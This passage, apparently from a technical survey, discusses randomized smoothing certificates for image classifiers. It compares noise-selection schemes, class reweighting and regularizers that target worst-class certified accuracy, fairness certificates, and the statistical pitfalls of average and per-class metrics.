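To test their certificate, Súkeník and colleagues set the noise level from an image's average distance D(x) to its 20 nearest training images:

σ(x) = σ_b · exp(r(D(x) − m)).

Here σ_b is a base noise level and m is a constant. They expected isolated images to lie far from the decision boundary and so to tolerate more noise. The rule does not use the class of an image or the width of its region. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, r was 0.01, so two images whose average distances differed by 10 had noise levels about 10% apart. The average σ was about 5% above σ_b.

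The varying noise gave higher certified accuracy than fixed noise at σ_b when σ_b was 0.12 or 0.25, particularly at radii near or beyond the sampling cap. When σ_b was 0.5, it generally did worse. Raising the fixed noise by 5% to match the average of the varying noise eliminated the improvements.

They also measured the standard deviation of the ten class-wise accuracies, without a radius requirement. The following values are averages over eight runs. Each cell gives overall accuracy in percent, followed by the standard deviation between classes in percentage points:

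| Noise in the vote | σ_b = 0.12 | σ_b = 0.25 | σ_b = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at σ_b | 85.1 / 7.6 | 79.2 / 9.7 | 67.4 / 12.2 |
| Fixed, 5% higher | 85.3 / 7.6 | 78.0 / 10.1 | 67.3 / 12.3 |
| Varying | 85.2 / 7.6 | 78.0 / 9.9 | 67.3 / 12.0 |

The spread between classes differs by at most 0.4 points between methods, which random variation in training could plausibly explain. At σ_b = 0.5, for instance, overall accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across nine training runs. Varying the noise did not reduce the spread on MNIST either.

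When Súkeník and colleagues applied varying noise to the networks published by Cohen and colleagues, the spread increased from 13.1 to 14.2 points at σ_b = 0.5. The networks had been trained at σ_b, slightly below the average noise in the vote, and Súkeník and colleagues suspect that this mismatch caused the increase.

Varying the noise during training sometimes reduced the spread, but the variation itself may not have been the cause. With r = 0.04 in training, the spread fell from 10.7 to 8.1 points at σ_b = 0.25 and from 15.3 to 11.7 at σ_b = 0.5. With r = 0.1, it rose to 23.0 at σ_b = 0.5. A controlled comparison used r = 0.01 in training and σ_b = 0.5. The spread was 13.5 points with fixed training noise, 12.1 with varying noise, and 12.0 with fixed noise that was 5% higher, so the benefit in that comparison came from slightly more training noise and not from varying it. There was no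 such control for r = 0.04, so its larger effect remains unexplained.

These results show that one cautious rule had little effect on class balance, but other valid rules might do better. Súkeník and colleagues suggest that distances between pixel values poorly measure how much two images differ in content. On synthetic data designed to suit the rule, combining varying noise with a slightly lower base noise level raised accuracy from 86.0% to 88.6% in 18 dimensions and increased the certified radii. In 400 dimensions, where r had to be as low as 0.005, accuracy did not change.

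### Choosing the noise by predicted class

A simpler approach assigns each class its own noise level, such as a low σ for cats and a high σ for ships. The true class of a new image is unknown, so the system must predict it before choosing σ, and an attacker can target that prediction.

Suppose the system uses σ = 0.25 for images that an ordinary network labels "cat" and σ = 0.5 for those it labels "dog". A cat image gets 95% of the votes at σ = 0.25, which gives a certified radius of 0.41. A change of size 0.1 might make the ordinary network label the image "dog". The system would then use σ = 0.5, and "dog" may win the vote. The radius of 0.41 does not cover votes at σ = 0.5, and the corrected certificate cannot help either, because σ has doubled over a short distance.

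The system therefore needs a guarantee for the choice of σ as well. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the usual formula remains valid if σ is the same throughout the certified ball, and they also formalized the proof in the proof-checking language Lean. Their method obtains the guarantee by smoothing twice:

1. A smoothed classifier with a fixed noise level predicts which σ to use. Its certified radius R_σ is the distance within which this choice cannot change.
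2. A second smoothed classifier uses the chosen σ to predict the class, with certified radius R_c.
3. The final certified radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

The failure rates of the two certificates add up, so each vote gets half of the permitted total. This reduces the radius only slightly, for example from 2.290 to 2.288 at σ = 1 and an observed vote share of 99%.

Sun and colleagues can choose σ freely mainly because σ does not change inside the ball, though they credit a different proof technique. Súkeník and colleagues had already noted that the worst-case boundary is flat again when both noise levels are equal. The dimension limit therefore does not apply within the ball, and σ can jump by any factor outside it.

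If every class has its own σ, the first vote in this approach must certify the class itself, and the final radius cannot exceed the radius from that vote. When the first vote is correct, the system could simply return its answer with at least as large a guarantee, so the second vote can only help by correcting a wrong class.

Sharing noise levels between classes avoids this. Suppose all animal classes use σ = 0.25 and all vehicle classes use σ = 1. For a picture of a cat, the first vote at σ = 1 gives 45% to "cat", 40% to "dog" and 15% to vehicles. No single class has a majority, but the animal classes together have 85%, which certifies the choice of σ = 0.25 within a radius of 1.04. If "cat" then gets 95% of the votes at σ = 0.25, the final radius is 0.41. The system can certify a cat image even when high noise makes cats and dogs hard to tell apart.

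### Later methods

In *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Jeong and Shin (2023) try several noise levels in turn instead of choosing σ separately. Their system removes the noise with a diffusion model and votes at the highest σ first. If no class gets a large enough share of the votes, it moves to the next lower σ. The certificate covers both the final vote and the possibility that altering the input makes another class win at a higher σ.

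For example, suppose the system requires a majority and finds one only at σ = 0.25, where "cat" gets 95% of the votes. That vote alone would give a radius of 0.41. But if "dog" got 40% at σ = 1, an alteration of size 0.25 might give it a majority there, so the certified radius is only 0.25. If "dog" had won at σ = 1, the system would have returned "dog" without trying a lower noise level. A class mistaken for others at high noise would therefore gain nothing from this method. Jeong and Shin call these high-noise errors over-confidence and fine-tune the diffusion model to reduce them. In one comparison, their methods raised accuracy without a radius requirement from 30.6% to 72.5%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 2 from 12.6% to 14.1%.

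*Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses a learned selector to choose σ and finds an advantage if the attacker does not target the selector, but a guarantee cannot rely on that condition. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) also warns that input-dependent noise can invalidate certificates. It therefore uses the original image's noise parameters for all altered copies during certification. In use, however, a system that receives an altered image does not have the original, so it cannot obtain those parameters.

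Sun and colleagues compared their method with that of Jeong and Shin and with fixed noise on CIFAR-10. All the systems used a diffusion model to remove noise. Both methods with varying noise chose among σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1 and included some fine-tuning, while the fixed-noise systems did not. Certified accuracy, in percent, was:

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
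|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 |
| Fixed, σ = 1 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Jeong and Shin | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| Sun and colleagues | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 6.7 |

Sun and colleagues' method beats Jeong and Shin's at every radius in the table except zero. But fixed noise at σ = 0.5 beats both at radii from 0.5 to 1.25, even without fine-tuning. The main advantage of varying the noise is that one system can certify both small and large radii. It takes about 60% longer than fixed noise to certify an image.

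Sun and colleagues give only these overall figures, without results by class, so it is unclear which classes benefit. Their training could also favor easy classes. They label each training image with the σ that gives it the largest radius and discard images that get no certificate at any σ. If many of the discarded images are cats, the system has fewer examples for learning the right noise level for cats. They give more weight to images whose best σ is rare, which balances the noise levels but does not balance the classes.

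Alfarra and colleagues, and Jeong and Shin, also report gains averaged over all classes. Jin and colleagues list input-dependent noise among earlier improvements to smoothing, but they kept σ fixed and changed the training to raise worst-class certified accuracy.

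## Training and certifying for the worst-off class or group (2021 to 2026)

An alternative to varying σ is to weight errors on the weakest class more heavily during training. Researchers developed this approach for adversarial training in 2021 and later adapted it to smoothed classifiers. Other methods certify fairness itself, for example by proving a limit on how far a shared model's predictions for one group can differ from those of a model trained only for that group.

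### Reweighting classes

Xu and colleagues use a simple model to explain why adversarial training hurts the harder class. Two classes have normal distributions whose centers lie equally far from zero on opposite sides, and one class is more spread out. An attacker can push every input toward the boundary, so adversarial training places the boundary as if the two centers were closer together, which moves it toward the spread-out class. With centers at −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, ordinary training gives error rates of 4.9% for the compact class and 12.1% for the spread-out one. Training against shifts of up to 0.5 changes them to 1.3% and 18.9%, while the average rises only from 8.5% to 10.1%.

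Fair Robust Learning limits how far the error of any class may exceed the average. The standard error is the share of unaltered images that the network misclassifies, and the boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that an attacker can alter to cause a misclassification. The algorithm measures the two errors separately for each class on a validation set, raises the weight of every class that exceeds the limit, trains further, and repeats.

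On CIFAR-10, reweighting lowered the worst class's standard error from 33.8% to 22.5% and raised the average from 15.5% to 16.0%. The worst boundary error fell only from 55.9% to 54.2%. When Xu and colleagues increased the weight on boundary errors for deer, the network made fewer of them but misclassified more unaltered pictures of deer. Training weak classes against larger perturbations worked better. Combined with reweighting, it cut the worst class's total error under attack from 82.7% to 69.5%.

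A smoothed classifier can also fail in two ways, by misclassifying an image or by classifying it correctly with too small a radius. Class weights can affect these failures very differently, as the earlier example of a narrow and a wide class shows. If errors on the wide class get a weight of w during noise training at σ = 1, the boundaries of the narrow class's region move to

x² = (ln(v₂/v₁) − 2 ln w) / (1/v₁ − 1/v₂),

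where the variances with noise are v₁ = 1.25 and v₂ = 5. After voting at σ = 1, the certified accuracies in percent are:

| Weight w | Narrow class, radius 0 | Wide class, radius 0 | Mean, radius 0 | Narrow class, radius 0.5 | Wide class, radius 0.5 | Mean, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8 | 45 | 72 | 96 | 31 | 63 |
| 1.2 | 99 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 37 | 62 |
| 1.4 | 96 | 60 | 78 | 55 | 43 | 49 |
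| 1.5 | 93 | 65 | 79 | 0 | 47 | 23 |
| 1.75 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 60 | 30 |

Without a radius requirement, a weight of 1.5 raises the weaker class's accuracy by 20 points and also raises the mean, because it corrects the excessive growth of the narrow class's region during noise training. At a radius of 0.5, the same weight removes every certificate from the narrow class, which gets at most 67% of the votes, at the center of its region, when it needs 69%. At a weight of 1.75, the narrow class has no majority anywhere, so it is never predicted. Someone who tunes class weights on plain accuracy could therefore eliminate another class's certificates without noticing.

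Several other methods for adversarial training followed. *GF-Score* (2026) lists many of them and notes that they all act during training. Class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training (CFA) adapts the strength of the training attacks to each class, and worst-class adversarial training (WAT) directly optimizes the result for the weakest class. CFA, WAT, Fair Robust Learning (FRL) and fairness-aware adversarial learning (FAAL) later served as baselines for smoothed classifiers.

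### A bound on the worst class's error

Jin and colleagues derived the first bound on the worst-class error of a smoothed classifier and based a training method on it. They start from the smoothed classifier's confusion matrix, written here with true classes as columns and predicted classes as rows. They set the diagonal to zero, so each column sums to the error for one class, and the largest column sum is the worst-class error.

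With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data, their theorem states that

worst-class error ≤ μ · ‖C‖ + O( √( μ²c / ((m − 8c)γ²) · (W + ln(nm/δ)) ) ).

The worst-class error on the left is for new images, while C is computed from the training images. ‖C‖ is the spectral norm of C, the largest factor by which C can stretch a vector. There are c classes, m training images in the smallest class, and n layers in the network, and the true class must win by a margin γ. W grows with the size of the network, its weights and the inputs. The factor μ is at most √c.

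The proof belongs to the PAC-Bayesian tradition, which bounds a model's error on new data by its error on the training data plus a penalty for how far training moved the weights. It has four steps:

1. An earlier theorem, by Morvant and co-authors in 2012, applies to a classifier with randomly perturbed weights. It limits how much the spectral norm of the confusion matrix can grow between training data and new data.
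2. If small changes to the weights and noise in the image alter the network's scores by less than γ/8, the confusion matrix of the smoothed classifier can replace that of the randomly perturbed one.
3. The sizes of the weight matrices give a limit on the penalty, which becomes the term W.
4. The largest column sum of a matrix is at most √c times its spectral norm. This turns a statement about the whole matrix into one about the worst class.

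Jin and colleagues call ‖C‖ the largest eigenvalue, but their proof and algorithm use the largest singular value, and the two differ unless the matrix is symmetric. In the example above with a weight of 1, the classifier mislabels 55% of the wide class and 0.2% of the narrow class. C's largest singular value is then 0.55, equal to the worst-class error, while its largest eigenvalue is √(0.55 × 0.002), or 0.03. If the narrow class had no errors, the eigenvalue would be zero whatever the error on the wide class, so the bound holds only for the singular value.

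The spectral norm follows the worst-class error closely when μ is near 1. Jin and colleagues generated 10,000 random confusion matrices for each of several sizes and found values of μ close to 1, especially with many classes. But matrices with independent random entries give all classes similar errors, particularly when there are many classes, and μ can be quite different when the errors are unequal. Suppose nine classes have an error of 5% and the tenth has an error of 50%, with all mistakes spread evenly over the other classes. The spectral norm is then only 0.17, so μ is 2.9, close to its maximum of 3.2. If the tenth class's mistakes all go to a single class, the norm is 0.50 and μ is about 1. The norm is therefore a good guide to the worst-class error when the network confuses that class with one other, as it may confuse cats with dogs, but a poor guide when the errors are spread over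 many classes.

The bound is too loose to be useful for a realistic network. For a plain network with 110 layers, 5,000 training images per class and γ = 0.1, a rough calculation puts the second term above 1,000, even if the weights do not amplify the input, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Step 2 also requires noise that, at least half of the time, leaves every score almost unchanged for all images at once. At γ = 0.1, the scores could move by no more than 0.0125, but the noise levels used for smoothing often change the predicted class. The theorem has no term for σ and concerns plain accuracy, without a radius. It is mainly useful as a reason to try reducing ‖C‖ in training, and experiments have to show whether this helps.

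### The eigenvalue regularizer

A regularizer is an extra term in the training loss. Jin and colleagues add one that penalizes mistakes according to their effect on ‖C‖:

1. At the start of each pass through the training data, classify every training image by a vote over 100 noisy copies and compile the confusion matrix.
2. Find the left and right singular vectors, u and v, that belong to the largest singular value. If slightly more images of class j move to class i, the singular value rises in proportion to G_ij = u_i v_j.
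3. Train on noisy images with the usual loss. For each image of class j that the vote assigned to class i, add G_ij times a measure of the distance between the network's output and the true label.

The third step needs this distance because the confusion matrix counts mistakes, and those counts do not change smoothly with the model's weights. Jin and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence and mention cross-entropy as an alternative. With cross-entropy, the method is a finer form of reweighting, in which an image of class j mistaken for class i counts roughly 1 + G_ij times.

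For the narrow and wide classes, G is 1 for wide inputs labeled "narrow" and 0 for the opposite mistake, so the penalty applies only to errors in the weaker class. In the ten-class example with scattered errors, each mistake in the weak class gets an extra weight of 0.32, and most mistakes in other classes get 0.03. If the weak class's mistakes all go to one neighboring class, each gets an extra weight of about 1. Images whose correct class wins the vote by a large enough margin get no penalty, so the regularizer does not directly enlarge their certified radii.

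### Results for the regularizer

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Cohen and colleagues' published CIFAR-10 models for ten epochs with their regularizer, and did the same with each of the four methods from adversarial training. The first two columns of figures below give overall and worst-class certified accuracy, in percent. The last three give changes in percentage points, averaged over the nine combinations of σ and radius at which the original models had any certificates. The figures for the other nine classes are based on the assumption that the same class remains the worst.

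| Fine-tuning | σ = 0.25, radius 0.25 | σ = 0.5, radius 0.5 | Change overall | Change in worst class | Change in other nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 / 32 | 41.4 / 14 | – | – | – |
| FRL | 59.4 / 34 | 41.4 / 16 | −0.6 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| CFA | 60.6 / 32 | 40.8 / 18 | −0.7 | +2.4 | −1.1 |
| WAT | 59.2 / 34 | 41.0 / 18 | −0.6 | +3.3 | −1.0 |
| FAAL | 60.2 / 36 | 40.2 / 16 | −0.5 | +3.1 | −0.9 |
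| Eigenvalue regularizer | 60.0 / 42 | 41.2 / 20 | +0.4 | +6.0 | −0.2 |

The regularizer raised worst-class accuracy in all nine combinations, and no other method did better in any of them. It also reduced the spread of certified accuracy across all ten classes at a radius of 0.12. On the models with added adversarial training, at σ = 0.12 and 0.25, it raised worst-class accuracy by 4 to 8 points and changed overall accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

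The size of these gains is uncertain. With only 50 test images per class, a gain of 6 points is three images, and a certified accuracy of 36% has a standard error of almost 7 points. Testing every method on the same images makes the comparison more precise than that standard error suggests, but the nine combinations come from only three models and one set of images. Certifying all 1,000 test images per class would reduce the standard error to 1.5 points. The comparison also lacks a model fine-tuned for ten more passes on noise alone, so extra training may explain part of the improvement, including the small rise in overall accuracy.

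The gains are smallest where the worst class is furthest behind. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1, its certified accuracy rose from 2% to 4%, a difference of one image, while overall accuracy was about 23%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the originally weakest class gained 6 points both without a radius requirement and at a radius of 0.05, but only 2 points at 0.15. Another class may have become the weakest after fine-tuning. Overall accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

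### Protecting a chosen class

A developer may know in advance which mistakes are the most harmful. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, let the developer assign a cost to each kind of mistake, and certify only against those that have a cost. If S is the set of classes that would be a harmful answer for a given image, the radius is

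R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_S)),

where p_S is the largest share of votes for any class in S. For example, suppose "cat" gets 60% of the votes at σ = 0.5, "dog" gets 30% and "car" gets 5%. The standard formula gives a radius of 0.19. If only "car" would be harmful, the radius is 0.47, although within that distance the answer may still change to "dog". For a class with scattered votes, this could restore certificates that the usual procedure withholds. It does so by guaranteeing less, so radii for classes with different sets S are not comparable.

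Xin and colleagues also trained models to protect chosen classes. Their simplest method gives these classes more weight in noise training. A second method, Margin-CS, adds a term that rewards larger radii for correctly classified images whose radius is below a chosen threshold, which can differ between protected and other classes. This term does little to correct misclassified images, whose radius is zero by definition, so their correction depends mainly on the ordinary loss. The eigenvalue regularizer, by contrast, works mainly on misclassified images.

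Each cell in the next table gives two percentages, the smoothed classifier's overall accuracy without a radius requirement and then the chosen class's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. The noise level is σ = 0.5. All mistakes on the chosen class count here, so the radius has its usual meaning. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 65.4 / 22.3 | 80.3 / 64.6 |
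| Noise, with more weight on the chosen class | 64.2 / 50.6 | 74.6 / 73.3 |
| Margin-CS | 67.5 / 54.8 | 79.6 / 81.1 |

On CIFAR-10, simple reweighting more than doubled the chosen class's certified accuracy and lowered overall accuracy by only 1.2 points. This gain is much larger than the eigenvalue regularizer's, but the tasks differ because Xin and colleagues protected a class selected beforehand. Nothing in their objective stops another class from becoming the weakest. They also report certified accuracy only for the protected class, so these figures would not show any certificates that other classes lost.

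Class-specific thresholds can also help after training. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes a low-compute test that approves images without running the full certification. The test limits the average rate of false approvals, but the rate varies by class. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12, the false approval rate was 12% for cats and deer. Setting a separate threshold for each class would control the rate in every class but require a larger calibration set to keep the same statistical confidence.

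### Certifying similarity to each group's own model

Fairness certificates address a different question from certified radii. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Input-agnostic Certified Group Fairness via Gaussian Parameter Smoothing*, consider a shared classifier fair if its output for members of each group is close to that of a classifier trained for that group alone. This Jin is not the author of the eigenvalue regularizer. The method uses Gaussian noise, but adds it to the weights of the classifier instead of the input:

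1. Train one classifier for each of K groups, with a penalty on the distances between their weights.
2. Average the weights of these classifiers to obtain the shared classifier.
3. To make a prediction, add random noise with standard deviation s to the weights many times and average the outputs.

The certificate follows from the same idea as a certified radius. Moving the weights by a distance d moves the center of the noise by d, and for outputs between 0 and 1 this can change the average output by at most d/(√(2π)s). If no two groups' classifiers are more than d apart, the shared classifier's weights are within (K − 1)d/K of each group's own. Its output therefore differs from that of the group's own classifier by at most

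(K − 1)d / (√(2π) K s)

for every possible input, including inputs unlike the training data.

The experiments used Adult, a set of census records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, and COMPAS, a set of criminal records for predicting whether someone will reoffend. The reported certificates are 0.0147 for Adult and 0.0114 for COMPAS, so the shared output would be within about 1.5 percentage points of the group's own. However, Jin, Zhang and colleagues describe the distance they used as the average between the shared classifier and those of the groups. The theorem requires the largest distance between two groups' classifiers, which is twice as large when there are two groups. The certificate for Adult would then be about 0.03, which is still small.

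A model can have a small certificate value and still serve one group worse than the other. If the best classifier for one group is right 90% of the time and the best for the other only 60% of the time, a shared classifier that matches both perfectly has a certificate of zero and an accuracy gap of 30 points. A strong penalty in the first step can also make all the group classifiers identical. The certificate is then perfect even if the common classifier is bad for one group, because the classifier assigned to each group is no longer the best one for it. Jin, Zhang and colleagues recognize that too strong a penalty harms accuracy, and that more noise in the weights improves the certificate but lowers accuracy.

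With moderate settings, the method reduced measured unfairness. On Adult, the difference between men and women in the share of positive predictions was 0.05 with the penalty on distances between weights and 0.20 without it, and accuracy was 84% in both cases. The method adds no noise to the input, so it gives no certified radius for anyone.

### Certifying performance in a fair population

Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, bound a model's average loss in a population that differs from the training data. Their certificate is the highest average loss the model could have in any population that has equal base rates and is within a chosen Hellinger distance ρ of the training data. Equal base rates mean that each label makes up the same share of every group. The Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and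 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

The simpler version lets only the sizes of the subpopulations change, with one subpopulation for each combination of group and label. If p_sy is the share of group s with label y in the training data and E_sy is the model's average loss there, the certificate is the maximum of

Σ k_s r_y E_sy, subject to Σ √(p_sy k_s r_y) ≥ 1 − ρ².

Here k_s is the share of group s in the new population and r_y is the share of label y, which is the same in every group. The maximum is exact, apart from sampling error, and a standard solver can find it.

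For example, suppose groups A and B each make up half of the training data, and 60% of A but only 20% of B have a positive label. The model misclassifies 5% of A, 30% of those in B with a positive label, and 10% of the rest of B, so its overall error is 9.5%. If ρ is below 0.15, every population with equal base rates is too far from the training data and there is no certificate, which Kang and colleagues take as a sign that the training data are very unfair. At ρ = 0.3, the certified upper bound on error is about 18%. The worst population is about 74% group B, and 62% of each group have a positive label.

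In that worst population, the error is 5% in A and 22% in B. The certificate limits only the average of the two errors, not the 17-point gap between them. Kang and colleagues do limit gaps between groups' predictions under a stronger condition. If the error is at most ε for every combination of group and label, the groups' rates of positive predictions differ by at most ε, both overall and among people with the same label. In the example ε is 30%, so this result still permits a gap of up to 30 points.

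Kang and colleagues also give a certificate that covers changes within the subpopulations. They tested both versions of the certificate on six datasets, comparing the bounds with the losses on 30,000 randomly generated fair populations. The bound was close to the worst observed loss when only the sizes of the subpopulations changed, and looser when their contents changed too. They warn that the certificate does not guarantee a fair prediction for every individual.

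One could apply this method to certified radii by assigning a loss of 1 to each image without a correct certificate at radius r and 0 to every other image. This would bound the share of uncertified images in any nearby fair population. That share is an average over groups, so one group could still have most of the certificates. Bounding the gap between groups would require bounding each group's certified accuracy separately.

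### The cost to other classes

The effect of helping the worst class on overall performance varied across experiments. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the versions of Fair Robust Learning that use larger perturbations for weak classes increased the average standard error by 1 to 2 points. On photographs of house numbers, combining them with reweighting lowered the worst class's standard error from 19.8% to 12.8% and the average from 9.4% to 7.7%. For smoothed classifiers, the other classes lost about 0.2 points each on average with the eigenvalue regularizer and about 1 point each with the four older methods.

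Simple reweighting reduced overall accuracy much more on Imagenette, by 5.7 points. If the classes are of equal size and the chosen class did not become less accurate, the other nine lost more than 6 points on average. Margin-CS improved the chosen class more and reduced overall accuracy by only 0.7 points, so much of the loss seems to come from the training method. This is uncertain, though, because in the example with the narrow and wide classes the change in the mean depends on the radius. A weight of 1.4 improves the weaker class at both radii, but it raises the mean by 6 points at radius 0 and lowers it by 14 at radius 0.5.

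The case for accepting lower average accuracy is strongest when someone may attack the system on purpose. Average accuracy measures performance on inputs that arrive at random, but an attacker can choose the class with the weakest protection. Xu and colleagues describe a traffic sign recognizer that performs well overall but is easy to fool on a few signs, which is unsafe for every passenger. They also mention face identification, where unequal robustness would give ethnic communities different levels of security. A higher average does not help people in the less protected group.

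One objection is that some classes are harder because noise destroys the details that identify them. Training cannot restore those details, so requiring equal performance mainly makes the other classes worse. A ten-class model that guesses at random has an error of 90% in every class and therefore meets the requirement perfectly. This is a good argument against making equality the only goal, but a weaker one against raising the lowest accuracy, because a method that raises the minimum has no reason to lower a strong class's accuracy unless this helps a weaker class.

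The worst-off class may also not be the most important one, and Xin and colleagues argue that a defense should concentrate on the most harmful mistakes. In their test on photographs of skin lesions, they treated classifying a malignant lesion as benign as ten times as serious as the reverse. SmoothMix, a standard training method, had an overall accuracy of 83.1% but recognized only 0.8% of the malignant lesions, because most lesions in the data are benign. Their method, Margin-CS, recognized 41.3%, still less than half, with about the same overall accuracy (83.2%). Its certified accuracy for malignant lesions at a radius of 0.5 was 34.4%, compared with 11.8% after ordinary noise training.

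## What average scores hide and how to report the gaps (2024 to 2026)

If nine classes have a certified accuracy of 64% and the tenth has 24%, the average is 60%, the same as when all ten classes are at 60%. A new training method could raise nine classes by 1 point each and lower the tenth by 9 points without changing the average.

Average certified accuracy guarantees a minimum for the weakest class only when the average is very high. With ten classes of equal size, an average of 95% means that the weakest class has at least 50%, because the other nine cannot exceed 100%. If the average is 90% or less, one class could be at zero, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 is far below 90%. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the average would have to exceed 99.9% to rule out a class at zero. The average also changes little when accuracy falls sharply in a small subgroup. If a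 group makes up 5% of the test images and its certified accuracy drops from 60% to 20%, the overall figure drops by 2 points.

### Average certified radius

The average certified radius combines results across radii as well as images, so a large radius on one image can make up for misclassifying another. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* proves that a classifier that returns the same class for every input can have an average certified radius above any given value, if enough noisy copies of each image are used. All of the classifier's votes agree, so its radius on images of that class is limited only by the number of copies.

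The paper's example has two classes of equal size and σ = 1. It compares the constant classifier with one that gets 90% correct votes on every image. The first three rows below are the paper's values, and the last applies the same formula to the usual number of copies:

| Noisy copies | Constant classifier | 90% correct votes on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
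| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.27 |

With 100,000 copies, the constant classifier has a much larger average radius than the other classifier. But its worst-class certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 is zero, compared with 100% for the other classifier.

Increasing σ helps the constant classifier as much as adding noisy copies does. On CIFAR-10, a classifier that labels every image "ship" would have an average certified radius of 0.38 at σ = 1 and 0.86 at σ = 2.25. The highest average certified radius for a trained network in the paper's CIFAR-10 comparison was 0.844.

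Real training methods do not go that far, but many of them raise the average radius through images that are already easy. At σ = 1, raising an image's vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much radius as raising another image's share from zero to 0.76. To test whether easy images alone could account for recent progress, the paper changed ordinary noise training in three ways. Partway through training, it dropped the images with a low share of correct votes. It then showed the network images with large radii more often, and replaced harmless noise on easy images with noise that fooled the network. The table compares this recipe on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 with noise training and with CAT-RS, a method from 2023 that treats easy and hard images differently. Certified accuracy is in percent:

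| Training | Average certified radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Focus on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

The average radius rose by 35%, while accuracy without a radius requirement fell by more than 9 points. Both newer methods do better at large radii, so someone who needs a radius of 1 would prefer either of them. But the average radius does not show that other images lost their correct predictions.

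The paper sorts images by difficulty and does not report results by class, but a link to class gaps is likely. The recipe dropped 20% of the training images at σ = 0.5 and 42% at σ = 1. Mohapatra and colleagues' networks misclassified about four fifths of the worst class at σ = 1, so a class like that could lose most of its training examples. Overall accuracy might not show this loss. At σ = 0.5, dropping a fifth of the training images, without the other two changes, lowered accuracy only from 68.7% to 68.4%.

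*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* recommends two replacements, one of which is the best certified accuracy at each radius across all noise levels σ. This compares training methods fairly but describes a deployed system poorly, because a deployed system has only one σ. If the best σ were also chosen separately for each class, the reported accuracy on cats might come from a model with σ = 0.25 and the accuracy on ships from one with σ = 1.

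The other replacement, the distribution of vote shares over the test images, is more useful for studying classes. Researchers can use it to calculate certified accuracy for any number of noisy copies without running the network again. At σ = 1, with 100 copies and a failure rate of 1%, an image needs a vote share of about 0.81 to be certified at a radius of 0.5, and 31.6% of test images reach that share with the model trained on easy images. A separate distribution for each class would give class-wise certified accuracy in the same way.

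### Sampling error in class scores

Per-class accuracies are less precise than the overall accuracy because each is estimated from fewer images. Jin and colleagues used 50 CIFAR-10 test images per class, so the estimate for a class with a true certified accuracy of p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/50), which is about 7 percentage points when p is 50%. The overall estimate has a standard error of about 2 points.

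Choosing the lowest of ten scores adds a bias. Suppose all ten classes have a true certified accuracy of 50%. Some will score lower by chance, and the lowest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors below the truth. The highest is on average as far above it, so a gap appears where there is none:

| Test images per class | Standard error (points) | Average lowest score (%) | Average gap between highest and lowest (points) |
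|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 39 | 22 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 45 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 48 | 5 |

The gaps on CIFAR-10 are too large to be explained by sampling noise. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, Jin and colleagues found a certified accuracy of 41.4% overall and 14% in the worst class. If all classes had the same true accuracy, the lowest class score would average about 31%, and a score of 14% or less would occur less than once in a thousand tests. The size of the gap is still much less certain than the fact that there is one.

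The bias is greatest when several classes have scores close to the lowest. Equalizing classes therefore makes the lowest score look worse than it is, and comparing the worst classes of two models could slightly understate the benefit of equalizing.

A different problem arises when researchers choose the worst class once and follow it, as Jin and colleagues did on Tiny-ImageNet. The lowest-scoring of 200 classes probably scored low partly by chance, either because of which test images were chosen or because of how that training run turned out. Further training by any method can undo the second kind of bad luck, which may explain part of the rise from 26% to 32% after fine-tuning.

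Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the common measures of gaps between groups have an upward bias. These include the difference between the highest and lowest score, the largest deviation from the mean, and the variance. The variance has a simple correction:

corrected variance = observed variance of the group scores − average of the squared standard errors.

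For the nine classes at 64% and one at 24%, the true standard deviation between classes is 12.6 points. With 50 test images per class, sampling error raises the observed value to about 14.3 points. The correction removes this excess on average.

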